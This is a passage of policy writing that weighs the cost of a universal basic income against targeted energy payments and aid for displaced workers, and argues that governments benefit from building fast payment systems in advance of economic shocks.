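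Large commitments lack this advantage. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a universal basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Because acting on a false alarm would be so expensive, a government would need much stronger evidence of permanent job losses before starting such a programme.

Targeted energy payments are easier to justify than either, because the households have already lost the money and no one has to estimate the probability of a breach. Like help for displaced workers, they depend on a system that can identify people and pay them quickly. Britain took months to prepare an energy discount, and American states took months to extend unemployment benefits. Building such systems early is a sound precaution because a government can use them whichever shock occurs.
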